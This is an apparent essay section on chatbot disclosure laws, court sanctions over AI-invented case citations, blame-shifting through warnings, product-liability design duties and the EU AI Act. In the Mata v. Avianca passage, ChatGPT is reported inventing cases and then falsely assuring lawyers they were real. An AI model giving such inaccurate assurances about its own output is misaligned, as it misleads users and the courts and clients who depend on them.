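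| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | The law sets no interval |
| California's SB 243 | Users whom the company knows to be minors, even if the chatbot would not mislead them | A disclosure that they are interacting with AI, and a reminder at least every three hours while the conversation continues |

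New York's notice must say that the user is not communicating with a human. The reminder that California requires for minors every three hours must also tell them to take a break.

These rules require fewer reminders than "every three hours" might suggest. If a woman in New York talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening, the company has to show her only one notice a day. If she lived in California and the chatbot was obviously a machine, the company would not have to remind her at all.

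Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has similarly required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York bill from the 2025–2026 session that would go beyond notices and ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

### Whether reminders help or harm

The main argument for reminders is that people can know a chatbot is not human without keeping it in mind. A teenager who would say, if asked, that her companion is software may stop thinking about it after an hour of affectionate conversation. The American Psychological Association supports such reminders. In its 2025 advice on AI and adolescents, it warned that young people are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them.

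The finding that nearly everyone knows a chatbot is not human does not answer this argument. It comes from British adults who had just exchanged a few messages about government policy. Some children or people in a mental-health crisis may be much less clear about what they are talking to, and even adults who answer correctly on a questionnaire may not have been thinking about it during the conversation.

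Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human could do harm. They wrote that users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and that some confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them. They added that reminding a lonely person that her confidant is not human may make her feel more alone.

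The first point has good support among adults and is a reason to expect little benefit from reminders. The second is plausible for some users, but its implications are less clear. A man who tells a chatbot about his debts because no human will hear of them might find a reminder reassuring and confide in the chatbot more. That would be a problem if the aim is to make him less dependent on it, though it would not make him lonelier. The third point is a prediction about how isolated people will feel, which can't be established by showing that users know what a chatbot is.

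Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing such reminders directly. In their experiment, an "AI, not human" banner stayed in view while people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, which is more exposure than either state's law requires in so short a conversation. The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, on how understood and cared for they felt, or on their willingness to repair the conflict. This is evidence against a large effect in either direction on ordinary users. But the participants had only just started using this chatbot, and the researchers had not selected them for loneliness. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could respond very differently.

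There is some evidence that a label can make an exchange less comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear this kind of loss, although feeling less heard after one message is a much smaller harm than becoming more isolated.

Researchers could use New York's law to help settle the dispute. They could follow users of companion chatbots there and in states without such a rule, from before November 2025 onwards, and compare changes in their loneliness, their time with the chatbot and their contact with other people. The comparison would work only if companies did not introduce the reminders everywhere at once. They would also need to look separately at the loneliest users, because a small benefit to most people could hide serious harm to a few.

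The effect of reminding users that a chatbot is not human may depend on what they can do after reading the reminder. Reminders to check a chatbot's answers seemed to help people who had some way of checking them. Similarly, a user with friends nearby might close the app and call one of them, but a user with nobody to call would learn nothing new and still have nobody else to talk to.

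## Who is responsible once the user has been warned

A lawyer who reads that chatbots invent things can nearly always act on the warning, because a court decision has a name, a date and a reference number, and she can look it up in minutes. Courts therefore hold lawyers responsible for invented cases in their filings, even when a chatbot invented them. It is less clear whether other users should be held responsible in the same way.

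### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca cited several court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research without understanding that it could invent cases, according to the law firm Steptoe. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, the court asked for copies. ChatGPT assured the passenger's lawyers that the cases "indeed exist" and were in reputable databases, and they then supplied what they claimed were copies, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

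Someone who had read ChatGPT's notice about inaccurate information might have expected a wrong date, but not an invented court judgment with made-up quotations, followed by a false assurance that it was real.

Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He also said he would not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the mistake at once, but they took a month and a half to do so. Mata is therefore a poor example of a court punishing over-reliance alone.

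Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers, and later called this expectation naive. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

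| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Not all of these lawyers were punished. Some entries record only a reprimand or an order to explain, and Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in 116 of the 587. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations in court filings, whose number is "necessarily wider".

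The rise in cases seems to count against Willison's hope, but it does not show that publicity had no effect. Far more lawyers probably use chatbots now than in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. If use has grown faster than the number of cases, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations has fallen, but nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

### A lawyer who ignored the judge's warning

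In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which did not exist. When Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation. She warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases, and he then submitted another brief with an invented case. He had put his first brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

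On 5 February 2026, Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, and she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Her warning was much better than the notice under a chatbot's text box. She named the kind of error just after he had made it, and she had the power to punish him. The warning was also easy to act on. If looking up a case takes five minutes, he could have checked all 60 in five hours and found a fake about every 21 minutes. He evidently did not want to spend the time, and more information about chatbots would not have changed that.

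He and the lawyers in Mata did check in a sense, but they used AI to do it. A lawyer who has learned only to "verify" might do the same, so a warning should tell her to find the case in a legal database and read it.

Courts also expect lawyers to have heard about the problem from the news. On 9 September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had invented while summarising the trial. Aarons said he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate", or make up facts. Justice C. Shannon Bacon replied that lawyers relying on hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

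Her reply isn't fully convincing, because most of those stories are about invented citations, and a lawyer could know them well without expecting a chatbot to add witnesses to a transcript he had given it. The operators in the Berlin experiments also seemed to watch mainly for the kind of failure they had seen. But Aarons had the transcript and could have checked the summary against it, so the fine still seems fair.

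### When it is fair to blame the user

A warning makes a user more blameworthy only if she could have used it to prevent the harm. She has to know what kind of error to look for, have enough time and skill to find it, and have some choice about whether to rely on the system. Lawyers usually meet all these conditions. The Swedish drivers knew that they might have to steer around an object, but had about three seconds to realise that their car would not do it for them.

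People who represent themselves in court fall somewhere in between. They can often check whether a case exists but may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument, and many presumably use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer. A court can strike out a fake citation without treating the person who filed it like a professional who was paid to read it.

Lawyers also had a duty to check the cases they cite before chatbots existed. Failla held that the lawyer in Flycatcher would have broken the rules even if she believed his full explanation, because he had cited cases without reading them. His responsibility came from his job and would have been the same if ChatGPT had carried no notice. The court cases are therefore weak evidence that a notice makes ordinary users responsible for a chatbot's errors.

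Judges have made the same mistake as the lawyers they sanction. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. The order cited a decision that did not exist and statements from fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The appeals court did not accept the judge's description of the errors as "clerical". Holding the person who signs a document responsible for its contents at least treats judges and lawyers alike.

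### Informing people or moving the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility can fall unfairly on a human who had little control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the system. The Observer columnist Naughton lists people in this position, including the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber car.

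A warning can shift blame to a user who has no practical way to follow it. Suppose a hospital tells a nurse to verify every dose that an AI system proposes. She receives 60 proposals in a shift and each check takes five minutes, so she would need five hours that she does not have. She accepts most of them unchecked. When one harms a patient, the hospital can point to its instruction, even though it decided how much time she had.

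But holding people responsible can also make them more careful. In one of Skitka's experiments, students who expected to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. A lawyer who could escape a fine by blaming ChatGPT would have less reason to look anything up, and his clients would suffer for it. Elish's argument is weak in his case because he had full control over filing the brief, the step that mattered.

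More than one party can also be to blame for the same harm. The jury in the Florida Autopilot case held both the driver and Tesla responsible. A judge who fines a lawyer does not consider whether the chatbot's maker did anything wrong, because the maker is not a party to the case. Even a fair fine gives the maker little direct reason to fix the fault. Elish's concern applies here too if everyone treats the matter as closed once the lawyer has paid.

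So a warning can both inform its reader and move blame onto her. That is fair if she gained enough control over the outcome to justify the extra blame. The hospital could give the nurse that control by allowing time for the checks or having her check only the doses most likely to be wrong.

### Faults that the maker could remove

Safety engineers first try to design a hazard out, then guard people against what remains, and only then warn about it. Unlike a warning sticker, a guard over a saw blade protects a tired worker who has never read the manual.

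American product law has moved towards the same order. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarize the law, and many courts follow them. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, a seller who gave a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe for people who followed the warning was not defective.

As quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, the Third Restatement (1998) instead requires the maker to adopt a safer design that "can reasonably be implemented", rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. If no such design is available, adequate instructions and warnings are normally enough.

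FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, even though he had seen a prominent warning against it. The warning pictured an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. His tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that other companies already had, and the manufacturer was held liable despite the warning.

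Users do not always win such cases. *In Compliance Magazine* quotes a legal scholar, Professor Owen, who thinks that someone who ignores a warning about an evident danger should ordinarily not recover damages, unless the manufacturer had a simple way to design the danger out.

A lawyer who has to pay a fine would probably have no claim under the Restatement, which covers harm to people and property. The principle is still useful for deciding what a chatbot's maker ought to do. A program can look up every case in a database before displaying it and remove any it cannot find. Judging whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is much harder. The maker could therefore remove many of the invented cases and warn users that the real ones may not support their argument.

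Legal research tools that retrieve real documents have not eliminated either problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Current versions may do better. But an April 2026 appeals court ruling concerned a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that the court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

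Makers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose chatbot can go wrong in thousands of ways, and a company that fixed them all first would never release it. Access to legal databases also costs money, and users who never ask about law would help pay for it. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, argues that consumers should be able to choose cheaper but less safe products. The Restatement also allows for such costs, since it requires only designs that makers can reasonably adopt.

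This reply is stronger for obscure faults than for one that has been in the news since 2023, and stronger when the person who chooses the cheaper product also bears the risk. The client in Flycatcher lost the case because of how his lawyer used AI, and a cheaper chatbot would have done little to make up for that.

### Warnings that their authors expect people to ignore

A warning can be true and still be insincere. Someone who writes "Check important info" implies that they want people to check. If a company knows that hardly any of its users do, and keeps the notice only in case its lawyers need it, the company is pretending to give advice.

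A warning can be sincere even if the person giving it expects it to be ignored. A doctor may tell a smoker to quit while doubting that he will. She is sincere because she would be glad if he did, and because she will suggest something else, such as nicotine patches, if he does not. A company that learns users ignore its notice can show the same sincerity, for example by attaching the notice only to doubtful answers or making sources easier to open.

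A warning is harder to defend when the company would not want its customers to follow it. Microsoft's terms describe Copilot as entertainment, and if customers believed them, few would use Copilot for work. Microsoft could reply that terms of use set out its legal position and that nobody mistakes them for advice. In that case, Microsoft should not count the terms as a warning when a customer is harmed.

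The Second Restatement assumed that people would heed a warning, which was more reasonable for a manufacturer that never saw its customers again than it is for a chatbot company. The chatbot company can check whether its warning works by counting how often people open the sources it displays, or by testing two versions of a notice on different users, so if it does not know, it has usually chosen not to find out.

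### The cost of scaring people off good advice

Too much caution mainly harms users, and the company that wrote the warning may never hear about it. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 950 right. People follow 90% of its answers without a warning and 80% with one, whether the answers are right or wrong. The warning then leads people to follow 5 fewer wrong answers and 95 fewer right ones.

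| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 45 | 40 |
| Right answers followed | 855 | 760 |

In this invented example, the notice stops five people from following wrong answers and leads 95 to reject right ones. Without the notice, the five might have sued the company, but the 95 will not sue over it because people who ignore good advice seldom find out that it was good. A company that thought only about lawsuits would therefore warn too much. Most companies also want people to use their products, which gives them a reason to warn less and may partly explain why medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared.

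The loss is greatest for people with no other source of help. A woman who doubts a chatbot's correct answer about a rash can ask her doctor, if she has one. A man representing himself in court may have nobody else to explain a filing deadline, so if a warning scares him away from chatbots, he might avoid a fake citation but miss the deadline.

Whoever wrote the warning can reply that following a wrong answer is sometimes much more harmful than rejecting a right one. For the warning to be justified here, it would have to be over 19 times as harmful. That could be true of drug doses, but it is unlikely for most questions about a cold. A company that wants to justify a cautious notice should be able to say which kind of question it has in mind.

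### The case for warning people anyway

The strongest defence of warnings is that people have a right to know the risks of what they use and to decide which ones to take. This defence holds whether or not warnings change behaviour. A surgeon tells her patient about a one-in-a-thousand complication even though nearly everyone goes ahead with the operation. The conversation still matters, because the few who refuse have used their right to decide and the others have agreed to a risk they know about.

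In product law, *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* similarly argues against making injured people prove that an adequate warning would have prevented their injury, because this requirement would give sellers too little incentive to warn about risks they cannot remove. On this view, a seller's duty to inform should not end because nobody can show what a particular customer would have done.

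Warnings also cost little to add, so even a tiny benefit could justify them. If a notice prevented one serious error for every 100,000 users, it would prevent 1,000 among 100 million. The experiments on chatbot notices were far too small to detect such an effect. The notice would still have to avoid scaring people away from much good advice, and a mild notice is less likely to do that than an alarming one.

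These are good reasons to inform people, but a vague notice gives them little information. A patient told only that surgery can go wrong cannot give informed consent, so the surgeon describes the complication and how likely it is in this operation. Likewise, a company that appeals to its users' right to know should tell them where its own tests have shown the chatbot fails. Warning a patient about infection also does not excuse a surgeon from sterilising her instruments.

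The right to decide is also limited to risks to oneself. Aarons may have been free to risk his own reputation, but his client was appealing against a life sentence and presumably had no say in how the brief was written. Whether the warning prevents errors matters much more when other people bear the risk.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to educate and inform people who work with AI. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, weakened this requirement.

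Under the new Article 4, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know and where they will use the system. But companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (Council of the European Union, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) justifies this by describing strict obligations as unsuitable for some companies and a burden on smaller ones in particular.

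Article 4 applies to organisations that develop AI and to "deployers", which use it for their work. A European law firm that uses AI therefore has to support its lawyers' AI literacy. Under the definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, someone who uses a chatbot for personal purposes is not a deployer, so Article 4 does not require training for people preparing their own court cases.

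According to European Commission guidance, employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, even under the stricter wording. A policy brief by interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. The new wording makes it easier to comply without such evidence. An employer might partly satisfy it with a short text like the one in the Estonian experiment, which did not detectably improve pupils' reliance.

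The Act's further requirements for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain safety laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text. Article 9 follows the engineers' order of design first, then protective controls, then information and training.

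| Article | What it requires | Whether anyone must prove that the measure works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | No |
| 13 | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits | The provider must test the system's accuracy, but not whether the instructions change what people do |
| 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively, while staying aware of automation bias | No specific test of whether overseers catch errors |

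Article 13 requires much more than a notice that a system can make mistakes. The instructions must give the expected level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also include how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which the Loomis cautions left out. But the instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, so a hospital could receive excellent ones and never pass them on to its nurses.

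Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness is a reasonable aim, but people who are aware of this tendency can still fail to catch the system's errors. In the crew experiment by Skitka and Mosier's team, training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other.

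For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Separate checks might work better if the second person does not know what the first decided, because then neither can leave the job to the other.

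None of these articles explicitly requires proof that a warning or a course improves reliance, and neither do the American laws on chatbot reminders. Article 9 comes closest. It requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable safety measures, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If a provider relies on a warning to reach that level, a regulator could reasonably ask for a trial showing that people who see the warning catch more of the system's errors than people who don't, and still accept its correct answers.
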